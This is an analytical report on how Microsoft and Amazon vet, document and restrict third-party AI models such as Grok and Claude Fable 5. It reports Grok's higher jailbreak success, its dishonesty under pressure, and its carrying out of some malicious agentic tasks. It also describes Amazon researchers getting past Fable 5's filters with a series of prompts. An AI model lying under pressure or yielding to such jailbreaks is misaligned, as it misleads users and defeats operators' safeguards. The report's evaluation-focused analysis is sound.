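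Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning* (2026), the card for the version that works through problems before answering, still had the "less aligned" wording in May. By June, Microsoft had put a blunter and more specific warning on *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, the card for the version that answers immediately. The warning described the model as "less safe" than other Azure Direct models, with a higher risk of producing hateful, sexual or violent content or content that glorified self-harm, and as more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

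Microsoft had previously said that customers "should" use both a safety message and the filter. It now also said that it "required" them to do so, but conceded that these safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks".

The new wording is more useful to a buyer. "Less aligned" is vague to someone outside the field, but a school choosing a model for a homework helper would understand a warning about a higher risk of sexual content. However, the June card no longer mentioned Microsoft's own fixed safety prompt. Microsoft may have kept the prompt without saying so, or removed it and made customers responsible for writing one.

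Microsoft handled Grok 4.20 less carefully. It released the model in public preview, and in May 2026 the safety finding on the model's card, *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* (Microsoft, 2026), was about Grok 4.1. A customer reading the card couldn't tell whether Microsoft had tested the newer model and found the same faults or had just copied the old text.

Copying seems more likely, because the same card warned that the model might handle complex problems less well than "the reasoning variant", which this model was. The card for Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning had the same mistake. Microsoft may still have tested Grok 4.20 properly, but at that point the card was poor evidence that it had.

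The "less safe" finding also appears on the card for Grok 4.3, Microsoft's *grok-4.3*. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Adds Grok 4.3 to Foundry for Enterprise AI Workflows*, Microsoft promoted the safety protections that Foundry applies to the model by default, but on the card it said that such protections would probably not be enough.

Grok 4.6 reached Foundry on 26 August 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website* (2026), a log of changes to xAI's site. Three days later, the model's card, Microsoft's *grok-4.6*, had no safety section. Microsoft listed uses it didn't recommend, such as medical decisions without human oversight, but reported no evaluation and required no particular safeguards. In its launch announcement, the company attributed the benchmark results to the model's provider and encouraged customers to run their own evaluations.

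| Model | Date of card | Microsoft's finding | Safety message and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4** | September 2025 | "Less aligned" | Customers "should" use both |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning** | May 2026 | "Less aligned" | "Should"; Microsoft also adds a fixed safety prompt |
| **Grok 4.20 Reasoning** | May 2026 | Repeats the finding on Grok 4.1 | Repeats the advice on Grok 4.1 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning** | June 2026 | "Less safe" | Microsoft requires both |
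| **Grok 4.6** | August 2026 | None | No specific requirement |
| **Grok 4.3** | September 2026 | "Less safe" | Microsoft requires both |
| **Grok Code Fast 1** | November 2026 | "Less safe" | Microsoft requires both |

Grok 4.6 may be safer than its predecessors, but if so, Microsoft didn't report the improvement. Or Microsoft may have listed the model before finishing its model card. Microsoft sells Grok 4.6 directly, so by its own rule it should have evaluated the model.

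Microsoft hasn't withdrawn the older warnings. In late November 2026, its card for *grok-code-fast-1*, a programming model on Foundry since 2025, still included the "less safe" finding.

None of these cards gives a failure rate in its text. For numbers, Microsoft refers customers to a benchmark tab and to the chart that plots safety against quality. Microsoft says the chart shows "significantly higher jailbreak success rates" for several Grok models. But its published method for that chart uses harmful requests with no jailbreak added, so unless Microsoft tested Grok differently, the chart shows only that these Grok models fulfil more of those requests than other models do.

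### Why xAI's results look better

xAI published much more favourable figures. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company reported that the model answered 0% of harmful requests, and no more than 1% when the tester added a jailbreak. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives rates of 5% to 7% for harmful requests and 0% to 2% for jailbreaks.

The jailbreak rate for Grok 4.1 is lower than the rate for plain requests, even though a jailbreak should make a model easier to misuse. This is probably because xAI looked for requests the model "previously would have refused". If so, the jailbreak successes are in addition to the plain requests that Grok already answered.

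xAI also found a mistake in its earlier tests. Its set of harmful requests covers six languages, but for previous model cards it had tested only the English ones. The 0% for Grok 4 Fast therefore says nothing about a user who asks in Arabic or Russian. xAI warned that the old and new figures aren't directly comparable, so the rise to between 5% and 7% doesn't show that Grok 4.1 is less safe.

xAI and Microsoft probably disagree largely because they count different things as harmful. xAI's test for Grok 4 Fast covers serious crimes, such as terrorism, hacking, making weapons and the sexual abuse of children. Microsoft's complaint is mainly about hateful, sexual and violent content and the glorification of self-harm. The two lists overlap, but a racist joke or an explicit story about adults would count against Grok only in Microsoft's review. xAI says customers can add an instruction that prohibits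 adult content, which implies that the model may produce it without one. So a model could do very well on xAI's test and badly on Microsoft's without either company making a mistake.

The system prompt probably matters too. xAI tested Grok 4 Fast with safety instructions before every conversation and found that they enabled the model to refuse "far more harmful requests", but it didn't publish the refusal rate without them. It tested Grok 4.1 with the prompt from its own live service. Microsoft doesn't describe its test prompts on the cards, but if it tested the models without these instructions, it would have seen worse behaviour. Its decision to attach a fixed safety prompt to Grok 4.1 suggests that it also found such instructions useful.

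xAI's input filters explain less of the gap. They block requests about subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse. But xAI reports the results for the Grok 4.1 model separately from those for its filters, so the filters don't seem to account for the model's low rates. They can also fail. The filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted knowledge of biology, and 20% when the tester added an attack.

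The companies may also have tested different versions. xAI's November 2025 card covers the Grok 4.1 models in its consumer apps, while Microsoft sells Grok 4.1 Fast. This could explain a difference on one model, but a fault in a single version wouldn't explain why Microsoft reached similar conclusions about Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast, Grok 4.3 and Grok Code Fast 1.

Both companies' results could be correct. Microsoft compares Grok with other models, so Grok could refuse 95% of harmful requests and still be the worst of a group in which the others refuse 99%. However, Microsoft describes the difference in jailbreak success as significant, and its finding deserves some weight because it went against the company's commercial interest, since Microsoft earns money when customers choose Grok.

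xAI's own results also become less reassuring when Grok acts as an agent. Grok 4.1 in its reasoning mode carried out 14% of explicitly malicious tasks, such as fraud and cybercrime, without any jailbreak. In a separate honesty test, Grok 4.1 lied under pressure on 46% to 49% of questions, compared with 43% for Grok 4. A company that used Grok to handle refunds would care about both results, and Microsoft mentions neither problem in its finding.

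### What Amazon published

Amazon began selling Grok more than a year after Microsoft. AWS announced the first version, Grok 4.3, on 15 June in *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026). It recommended the model for customer support, web development, case law research and questions about financial documents. The announcement included no safety results or warning. Jiang, writing for xAI, and AWS jointly wrote a longer launch post, *Introducing Grok on Amazon Bedrock*.

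Grok 4.3 is one of the models that Microsoft calls "less safe". An insurance company considering it for a customer support chatbot would read on Foundry that it has a higher risk of producing hateful content and must be used with a safety message and a filter. In Amazon's announcement, the company would read that the model suits customer support. Bedrock doesn't apply a filter by default, so the company could launch the chatbot there without one, unaware that Microsoft requires it.

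AWS added Grok 4.6 on 18 August, eight days before Microsoft did. AWS's model card, *Grok 4.6*, has a section headed "Usage Considerations and Limitations", but it only explains how to adjust the amount of reasoning. The rest of the card covers prices, regions and sample code. The day after the launch, AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) that customers could send requests to the model across several regions. On 28 August, AWS made the model available in GovCloud, its US government cloud (AWS, 2026).

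By November, AWS offered Grok 4.3, 4.6 and 4.7 on Bedrock. AWS's *xAI*, the page that lists them, praises Grok 4.3 for its "low hallucination rate", meaning that it rarely makes things up. This may be true, but it doesn't contradict Microsoft's finding, because a model can be accurate about financial documents and still write abuse when a user asks for it.

Amazon may have tested Grok privately and reached a different conclusion from Microsoft's. It may also have different standards, since some customers want a model that refuses less. But Microsoft's warnings about earlier Grok models had been public since September 2025, so Amazon had good reason to check for the same problems before June 2026.

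The two hosts differed much less on Grok 4.6. Microsoft's late-August card contained no safety finding, and neither did Amazon's. For worldwide use, both charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens.

### After the image scandal

In January 2026, Grok caused another scandal by producing sexualised pictures of people. Digital Watch's *Microsoft brings Grok AI to Azure* cites researchers' estimate that Grok generated three million of them in 11 days, including thousands that appeared to show children.

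Customers couldn't have made these pictures with the Grok models that Microsoft describes on its cards, or with Grok 4.6 on Bedrock, because those models produce only text. The scandal matters more for judging xAI as a provider. The way xAI released and controlled its image tools gives a host some evidence of how seriously the company takes safety and how quickly it fixes faults.

Both hosts later added Grok models. In February, Microsoft put Grok 4.1 Fast into Copilot Studio, a tool businesses use to build their own agents. Microsoft said that every model in Copilot Studio goes through security, safety and quality evaluations before release. Later that month, it told Foundry customers that its evaluations indicated increased risks in the same model. A model can evidently go through Microsoft's evaluations without being as safe as other models.

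Microsoft's February warning about explicit content may not have been a response to the scandal. Moneypenny didn't mention the scandal in her post, and Microsoft had given a similar warning about Grok 4 the previous September. The fixed safety prompt was new, but Microsoft didn't connect that with the scandal either.

When Grok launched in Copilot Studio, xAI hosted the model outside Microsoft's systems, and xAI's terms applied instead of Microsoft's usual data protection commitments, according to PUPUWEB, which reposted Microsoft's notice to administrators. An administrator had to switch Grok on before anyone could use it.

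In September 2026, Microsoft added Grok to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. This time Microsoft made SpaceXAI a subprocessor, a supplier that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds SpaceXAI Grok models for Word, Excel, PowerPoint* (Shintaku, 2026) says that Microsoft's standard privacy and security commitments therefore apply. Windows Central's *Grok is now in Microsoft Copilot* adds that Grok works under Microsoft's own system prompts and guardrails, so users shouldn't expect the irreverent style it has on X.

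Microsoft first offered a preview to customers in its early-access programme, excluding those in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the countries of the European Free Trade Association, such as Norway and Switzerland. Administrators again had to opt in. Shintaku says Microsoft uses the same kind of switch for Claude, so the opt-in doesn't show special caution about Grok.

Microsoft says that models go through testing, safety validation and Responsible AI reviews before customers can use them (Quintet, 2026, *Microsoft Adds Grok to Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint*). Grok could reasonably do better in a review for Copilot than in the review for Foundry, because Microsoft controls Copilot's instructions and filters. A Foundry customer who builds a different product with Grok couldn't rely on that result.

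Later that month, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, began offering Grok 4.7 in its programming assistant to individual and business subscribers (GitHub, 2026).

### Disclosure or a condition of entry

Microsoft's treatment of Grok could mean that its review only informs customers about risks, or that the review sets conditions a model must meet before Microsoft will sell it.

The 82-day wait for Grok 4 is the best evidence that Microsoft set real conditions for offering the model. Microsoft gave up nearly three months of sales of a leading model, and says it spent part of that time working on safety with xAI. It also went beyond disclosure with Grok 4.1 by adding a safety prompt that no customer could turn off.

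But Microsoft may have waited for other reasons. Launching Grok 4 just after the pro-Hitler posts would have embarrassed the company whatever its red team had found. The extra work also didn't remove the problem. When Microsoft listed Grok 4, it still judged the model "less aligned" than its other models. If Microsoft had set a minimum standard, it was low enough for Grok 4 to pass.

The required safety message and filter are also conditions, but they apply to the customer and don't require xAI to improve Grok. Microsoft links them to its code of conduct for AI services, so it could presumably act against a customer who ignored them. Microsoft doesn't explain on the cards how it would detect this. Foundry turns the filter on by default, which should cover most customers, but a company could write a useless safety message and still appear to comply.

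Microsoft's later decisions fit better with a review meant to disclose risks than with one meant to block models. Microsoft has moved Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning and Grok Code Fast 1 from preview to general availability while continuing to call them less safe. It also kept adding new versions of Grok after several poor findings. The review seems able to delay a model and change the terms on which Microsoft sells it, but nothing in Grok's history suggests that a bad result would keep a model out.

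Grok 4.6 doesn't fit either explanation well. If the review is meant to tell customers about risks, Microsoft should have published its findings when it listed the model. If the safeguards are a condition of selling Grok, the card should have told customers to use them.

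## Published rules and required documents

Microsoft and Amazon publish rules for companies that want to list a product. Most of these rules concern security, law and commerce, and none sets a minimum safety score for another company's model. Both companies have published safety thresholds for the advanced models they develop themselves, but neither says that these thresholds apply to models it only hosts, such as Grok.

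### Microsoft's marketplace policies

Microsoft's certification policies for its online marketplace have no section on AI models, although customers buy most of Foundry's partner models there. The policies (Microsoft, 2024) include general ones that apply to every product and extra ones for particular types, such as virtual machines and Office add-ins. The document is dated August 2024, but Microsoft has updated at least part of it since then, because it covers Agent 365, which Microsoft announced in November 2025.

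The general policies prohibit products that contain or provide access to harmful or offensive content, such as sexually explicit material or anything that encourages crime. Products also must not endanger their users or run code that users wouldn't expect from the listing. Sellers must hold the rights to everything in the product and publish their terms and a privacy policy. The policies also discourage simple utilities that offer customers little value.

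The content rule is hard to apply to a language model because the model writes something new for each request, so a reviewer can't look through all its content as they could with an Office add-in. Taken literally, the rule would ban any model that a user could prompt to write an explicit story, which probably includes much of the catalog. Microsoft evidently doesn't apply the rule that way, and it doesn't say what rate of harmful answers would break it. The rule may not cover Grok, because Microsoft bills for the models it sells directly through Azure rather than through the marketplace.

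Microsoft publishes stricter rules for some products that companies build with models than for the models themselves. Agents in its Security Store "must pass tests for RAI" (responsible AI), and their files must pass security scans. A Teams app that generates content with AI must let users report harmful output, and its developer must act on the reports. Microsoft doesn't name the responsible AI tests or give a passing score, and it publishes no equivalent rule for the developers of the models inside these agents.

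Microsoft publishes exact limits for things that are easy to measure. A product's logo must be between 216 and 350 pixels square, and an agent for Microsoft 365 should respond within nine seconds.

### Getting a model into Foundry

Customers can ask Microsoft to add a model by searching the catalog for it, selecting "Request a model" and filling in the details. On the page that describes this process, Microsoft doesn't say who reads the requests, how long a decision takes or why it might refuse one. The page also has no instructions for model providers who want to submit a model themselves.

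The closest Microsoft comes to publishing a selection criterion for Azure Direct models is a sentence on the catalog cards, which describes them as "a select portfolio curated for their market-differentiated capabilities". This is a commercial criterion. The benefits listed below that sentence include unified billing and Azure's security, but not Microsoft's own safety evaluation.

The rules for the Hugging Face collection are more specific. Each model must use the safetensors format and load without running outside code, and developers can check both requirements before proposing a model. But Hugging Face doesn't say which licences Microsoft's distribution policy allows or what minimum results a model needs in the final speed tests.

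### Amazon's rules for sellers

Amazon's most detailed public rules cover machine-learning products on AWS Marketplace, its general shop for other companies' software. AWS's *Prerequisites for publishing ML product listings* sets out commercial and technical requirements. Sellers must register, set up the right account permissions and identify the model they want to list. They also need somewhere to store their logo and, if they supply one, their licence agreement.

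AWS also has a security requirement for sellers, who package their models in containers and upload them to AWS. AWS's *Preparing your product in SageMaker AI* tells sellers to scan the container for known vulnerabilities and fix any they find before continuing. This sets a clear standard for outdated software but doesn't cover the model's output.

The listing then goes through validation checks and reaches "Limited" status, in which the seller can test it privately. To publish it, the seller changes the setting to "Public", and AWS processes the change. In March 2025, AWS (2025) said sellers could now manage their listings "in minutes, all without requiring help from AWS Marketplace support". They could also connect their own publishing software to the marketplace to create and update listings automatically. At that speed, most of the checks must be automated, though AWS staff could still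 review some products before they become public.

It's unclear how much of this applies to Bedrock. In a guide for software companies, AWS links to a procedure for listing a model through SageMaker. For Bedrock Marketplace, it describes the advantages of listing but gives no procedure or requirements. It advises companies to contact their AWS account manager, who can help them through the Foundational Technical Review. AWS uses this review to vet products for AWS Marketplace, but doesn't say in the guide what it covers or whether Bedrock models go through it.

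| Published rule | Subject | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft's marketplace:** no harmful or offensive content | Safety | No measurable limit |
| **Microsoft's marketplace:** no threat to users' security and no unexpected code | Security | No measurable limit |
| **Microsoft's marketplace:** rights to all content, published terms and a privacy policy | Law | The seller must have each item |
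| **Microsoft's Security Store:** agents pass responsible AI tests | Safety | A pass is required, but the score isn't given |
| **Hugging Face collection:** safetensors files and no outside code at loading | Security | Yes; staff fix or exclude models that need outside code |
| **Hugging Face collection:** a licence that fits Microsoft's policy | Law | Required, but the policy isn't set out |
| **AWS Marketplace:** seller registration, permissions and a valid model package | Commerce and technology | The seller must have each item |
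| **AWS Marketplace:** no known vulnerabilities in the container | Security | Yes; sellers must fix any they find |

Only the two safety rules concern a product's output or actions. One is too broad to apply literally to language models, and the other covers agents.

### What the frontier frameworks cover

Both companies have also published a frontier safety framework, a policy for handling AI models whose abilities could cause severe harm to the public. The frameworks grew out of voluntary commitments that they and other AI companies made around a summit in South Korea in May 2024. These frameworks are much closer to admission rules, because they describe dangerous abilities and what the company must do when it finds them.

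Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) begins with a quick assessment of general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If a model does very well, Microsoft examines it for specific dangers and rates each as low, medium, high or critical. For example, a model poses a high cyber risk if it gives meaningful help to a fairly unskilled attacker planning a highly destructive attack, and a medium risk if it only helps such a person with parts of a simple phishing attack.

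Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium with ordinary safeguards. If a model is rated high or critical, Microsoft must add protections, test it again and bring the rating down to medium or low. Senior executives or their delegates then decide whether to approve the release. If Microsoft can't reduce the risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment. A model must therefore have a medium or low rating to be released, but Microsoft defines the ratings in words rather than numbers, and reviewers could disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help.

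In the 2026 version, Microsoft tracks five dangers. Three of them, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, were already in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025). The company has since added loss of control and harmful manipulation but hasn't yet set thresholds for these two.

Microsoft also rewrote the framework's scope to match new laws. It now assesses "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", including the EU's AI Act and laws in California and New York. The framework probably doesn't cover models that Microsoft only hosts, such as one from OpenAI or xAI, although this wording alone could include them. Microsoft says the framework "governs first party frontier model development", meaning the development of its own models, and doesn't mention models it only hosts. It also says it runs the assessment during a model's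 initial training, which it can't do for a model that arrives finished.

Another company's model comes under the framework if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. MAI-DS-R1, the version of DeepSeek R1 that Microsoft retrained in 2025, was probably far below the threshold.

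Amazon's February 2025 framework has a narrower scope. It covers "frontier models developed by Amazon" and doesn't mention models Amazon hosts for others. It sets one threshold for each of three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A model crosses the cyber threshold if it would enable someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. Amazon promises not to release such a model until it has added adequate safeguards and senior leaders have reviewed them. It also promised to revisit the framework at least once a year, but doesn't appear to have published a newer version.

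The gap matters most for models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for cyber risk. If Microsoft had built the model and given it the same rating on its own scale, the framework would have required Microsoft to reduce the risk before release. Because OpenAI built it, the framework doesn't clearly require Microsoft to do anything. Microsoft may have followed similar steps anyway or relied on OpenAI's work.

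There is a reasonable case for leaving hosted models out, because a developer knows its model best and can test it during training, and a full assessment by every host would repeat much of that work. The case is weaker when the developer has no comparable policy, or when its tests miss a fault that outsiders can easily find. A host could accept a strong assessment from the developer and do its own only when there isn't one.

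Other documents are consistent with a policy that also covers other companies' models. Microsoft says its Responsible AI Standard applies consistently to the models it develops "and deploy[s]", which could include hosted ones. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a set of answers to a voluntary international questionnaire, Microsoft says AI models are subject to "relevant evaluation" and that it has published more detail about its policies in some cases, but it gives no standard for admitting another company's model. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon answers questions about security and outside experts partly by referring to the framework for its own models.

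### How complete Foundry's model cards are

Foundry's model cards follow a template, with headings for topics including intended uses, training data and known limitations. The provider supplies much of the content. When a provider leaves a field empty, the card reads "The provider has not supplied this information." Microsoft sometimes adds findings of its own, as it did for Grok.

The May 2026 card for Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning has eight of these empty fields, including the model's architecture, its training time and a public summary of its training data. Microsoft supplies some of the information missing from two of them in a box at the bottom of the same card. The training cut-off date is blank, for instance, but the box gives September 2025 for the training data.

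Some of the completed fields contradict each other. The card lists the model's context window as 128,000 tokens in one place and two million in another, so a law firm with a 500,000-token case file couldn't tell whether it would fit. The card also lists six supported languages in the main text but "1 Language" in the box. These mistakes have little to do with safety, but they suggest nobody checked the card closely before Microsoft published it.

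An older card, Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* (2025), has more useful safety results from xAI. It gives xAI's 0% figure for harmful requests and the model's score of 0.08 on AgentHarm, which measures how readily an AI agent carries out malicious tasks. On an honesty test, the model was dishonest 47% of the time, and 63% when it answered without reasoning first. The newer card says only that safeguards "significantly" reduced successful attacks and refers readers to xAI's publications for the figures.

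The older card has no evaluation by Microsoft, even though Microsoft published its "less aligned" finding on Grok 4 in the same month. One card has xAI's numbers and the other has Microsoft's judgement, so a customer would have to look elsewhere to compare the two for a single model. The older card also describes xAI's own service and doesn't specify whether the version on Azure had the same safety prompt and input filters.

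The cards for OpenAI's older models are even emptier, although Microsoft sells these models directly and has worked closely with OpenAI for years. *OpenAI Fields*, a reference page for Microsoft's Aspire programming toolkit, reproduces the main text of several cards. The provider didn't fill in 16 fields for the image generator DALL-E 3, 15 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12 for the text model davinci-002 and ten for GPT-4. All four cards are blank under "Training, testing and validation".

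Even completed fields can be uninformative. The "Out of scope use cases" field on GPT-4's card, where a customer would expect to find unsuitable uses, contains a note that a preview version would retire no earlier than July 2024.

The empty fields show that Microsoft lists models without a complete card. If Microsoft requires a minimum set of documents from every provider, that set doesn't have to include the information missing from these fields. The blanks don't show that OpenAI withheld the information or that Microsoft never received it, since OpenAI has published long safety documents elsewhere. The page is also undated, and the text that Aspire reproduces ends before the template's section on responsible AI.

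### Amazon's cards for its own and other models

Amazon writes AI Service Cards for its own AI services. When Amazon described them in 2023, each card had four parts: an overview, the intended uses and limitations, the design of the service, and advice on using it well. The design part covered fairness and explainability and gave example results from a test on representative data. Amazon has since promised to publish information about the safety and security evaluations of its most advanced models, in service cards or similar documents.

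Amazon gives customers less information about other companies' models. Its card for Grok 4.6, for example, is mostly prices and sample code. AWS says buyers of machine-learning products on AWS Marketplace can read descriptions, documentation, customer reviews, prices and support information, but it doesn't mention safety evaluations. A provider could include one in its documentation, but buyers can't rely on that.

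Amazon isn't fully open about its own models either. The *Amazon Transparency Report*, an assessment by the university research centre Stanford CRFM, found that Amazon doesn't disclose the sources of any product usage data it uses to train its main model. So although a service card is a better document than a page of prices and code, it isn't a complete account of a model.

### Five models compared

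The documents a customer can expect depend on the model and how the host sells it. On Foundry, two offerings of the same model can carry different commitments.

| Model | Microsoft's evaluation | Terms on Foundry | Terms on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 4** | Promised if Microsoft sells it directly; unclear for versions on the partner list | Microsoft's terms, with a supplement for Llama | Meta's licence, which customers accept on first use |
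| **Mistral's models** | Promised if Microsoft sells them directly | For directly sold models, Microsoft's terms, with limits on security testing | Mistral's licence, which customers accept on first use |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | Promised for the direct version, but not for the one from Fireworks AI | Microsoft's terms for the direct version | AWS's terms for third-party content, plus DeepSeek's |
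| **Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning** | Done; the May 2026 card has the finding but no scores | Microsoft's terms, plus xAI's acceptable use policy | Not among the Grok models AWS listed in November 2026 |
| **A Hugging Face community model** | None | The model's own licence, which the card records | If the customer imports it, the licence under which they hold it |

The licence is the best documented of these items. Hugging Face says staff copy the licence details onto each model's card, and Microsoft publishes supplementary terms for the Grok and Llama models it sells. The Grok terms give xAI the right to enforce its own acceptable use policy, even though the customer bought the model from Microsoft. Customers can find xAI's restrictions on using Grok fairly easily, but not how often the model failed Microsoft's tests.

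Training data is harder to learn about. Both Grok cards say that xAI used public internet data, data from other companies, data from users and contractors, and material it generated itself, and that there is no public summary of the training data. A publisher could not tell from either card whether xAI had trained Grok on its books.

### Whether the hosts should publish their criteria

Neither company has fully explained why it doesn't publish safety criteria for other companies' models, but some of their statements suggest reasons.

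Speed is probably one reason hosts don't publish a list of required tests. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* says customers want the latest models "as quickly as possible after they're released". Hugging Face promotes software that can run some new models on Foundry the same day they appear. If Amazon published a list of tests that every model had to pass, it would have to finish them before each launch, while a competitor without such a list could start selling immediately. But publishing the list would slow a host down only if it included tests the host doesn't already run.

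Confidentiality is another likely reason. Microsoft says in its frontier framework that it will publish information about its own models while protecting commercially sensitive details and leaving out anything that could help people cause harm. The same concerns apply to a provider's unreleased model. xAI might refuse to give Microsoft early access if Microsoft planned to publish every failed test, and attackers could use a list of working jailbreaks.

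Providers could also train their models to pass a test they know in advance. A model trained on the exact questions might score well but fail on slightly different ones. Keeping some questions secret can help prevent this, as CAISI did by using private tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

These are good reasons to keep test questions and some results private, but they don't justify withholding the criteria. Driving examiners publish the skills they test and the number of faults they allow without telling each learner the route. Microsoft similarly describes each level of danger for its own models, and what happens when a model reaches it, without publishing the tests.

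Microsoft says it prefers descriptive thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is still developing. A fixed standard could go out of date quickly, but Microsoft could revise published admission criteria and date each version. It already replaces tests that have become too easy, since it uses a benchmark for its first frontier assessment only if the best models typically score below 70%.

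Published criteria could do some harm. Providers might do only the minimum, and customers might take a pass to mean that a model is safe for any purpose. A host may also worry about legal claims if it lists a model that turns out not to meet its standard. But customers can already read too much into the statement that Microsoft has "evaluated" a model, and they would be less likely to do so if they knew what the evaluation covered.

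Microsoft could start with the models it sells directly. It could name the harms it tests for, say whether its tests include jailbreaks, and explain how it responds to different failure rates. For example, it might require a safety prompt at one rate and keep the model in private preview at a higher one. Amazon could do the same for Bedrock's serverless models, or say that it relies on providers' tests. Either company could also require a few fields on every model card, including the date and version of the last safety test and who ran it. Providers could supply these without revealing how they built their models.

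## Refusals, restricted releases and removals

No public record shows Microsoft or Amazon refusing a named model on safety grounds, or removing one for that reason on its own initiative. Models have reached the catalogs late, carried warnings or disappeared for weeks, but the host often didn't make the decision.

| Outcome | Clearest case | Who decided | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused** | No named model | – | – |
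| **Delayed** | Grok 4 on Foundry, by 82 days | Microsoft | Extra safety work after the pro-Hitler posts |
| **Private preview** | Grok 4 on Foundry, according to unnamed sources | Microsoft | Concern about the posts and red-team results |
| **Listed with a warning** | Several Grok models on Foundry | Microsoft | Its own tests found them less safe |
| **Limited by the provider** | Claude Mythos Preview on Foundry; Claude Mythos 5 on Bedrock | Anthropic | Hacking ability |
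| **Limited by a government** | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on both clouds, June 2026 | The US government, then Anthropic | A reported jailbreak |
| **Removed after a complaint** | None known; Pixtral Large stayed on Bedrock | – | – |
| **Retired as obsolete** | Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Bedrock | AWS or Anthropic; AWS doesn't specify | A newer version |

Some models have probably been refused without anyone naming them. Hugging Face, for example, doesn't name any models that staff have excluded from its Foundry collection for needing outside code, though that rule concerns files rather than dangerous answers. Microsoft kept DeepSeek's app out of its app store but sells the model behind it.

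Ordinary retirements are easy to recognise because customers get months to switch, which a host would be unlikely to allow if it had found a serious danger. In October 2025, for example, AWS told customers in its *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* to move from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 by April 2026.

The same log records no removal for safety reasons between September 2024 and May 2026, but it has gaps and errors, so it could have missed one. It mentions DeepSeek V3.1 in a note about batch processing but never records the model's arrival. It also dates the retirement notice for Claude Opus 4 to October 2024, more than seven months before the model's launch.

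### Models that Anthropic restricts

In May 2026, Microsoft listed Claude Mythos Preview in the same table as the ordinary Claude models, with its languages and context window. Customers could use it only if Anthropic approved them, so the model was in the catalog but unavailable to almost everyone who saw it there.

Amazon also restricted the next version, Claude Mythos 5. AWS (2026) announced in June that the model was available only to a small group of customers who already had Mythos Preview. In its launch post, AWS explained that the model's skills have both harmful and beneficial uses. For example, a model that can find software flaws for a bank's security team can also find them for criminals.

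Everyone else could use Claude Fable 5, the same model with extra filters. When a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health looks harmful, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In September, AWS (2026) said that Anthropic had made the newer Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model", with rules on access, data retention and safety review that apply wherever it is sold.

These safety restrictions would exist even if neither host vetted anything, though the hosts do have some influence. Amazon and Microsoft belong to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos so they can secure their software. AWS says it has worked with Anthropic and the other members to improve the models' safeguards.

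According to Goargula AI News (2026), a news aggregator, Microsoft kept Fable 5 from its own staff while its lawyers studied Anthropic's requirement to store prompts for 30 days, but customers could still use the model through Foundry. If this is right, the concern was confidentiality, so the restriction wouldn't count as a safety refusal.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Fable 5 went on sale through Bedrock the same day. Microsoft also announced it on Foundry. Three days later, Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers, partly because of something Amazon had found.

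Amazon's researchers used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that Fable 5 was supposed to withhold. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about the model with senior US officials, according to media reports collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026). GeekWire cites a report that at least five companies, including Amazon, contacted the administration before it acted.

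On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Washington time.

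AWS told Bedrock customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The State of AI, a small news site, says Microsoft's services lost the models too. Other Claude models stayed available on both clouds. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft moved Claude on Foundry to general availability on 29 June, while the two newest models were still suspended.

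The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The next day, the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod found Fable 5 active again on Bedrock, in five regions instead of two (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026)). Foundry customers got it back soon after. Mythos 5 had returned a few days earlier for some American organisations that the government had approved.

This is the closest known case to a host removing a model for safety reasons, but the government ordered the restriction, and Anthropic extended it to everyone. Amazon could have stopped selling Fable 5 when its researchers found the problem, but there is no sign that it did so before Anthropic asked.

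The episode is also the best public evidence that Amazon tests other companies' models for dangerous behaviour. It doesn't show that Amazon tests models before listing them, because Jassy's warning came two days after the launch. The researchers may have started earlier, or the government may have asked for the test. Nolan cites an unnamed source who told Politico that officials had requested Amazon's feedback. Amazon replied that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

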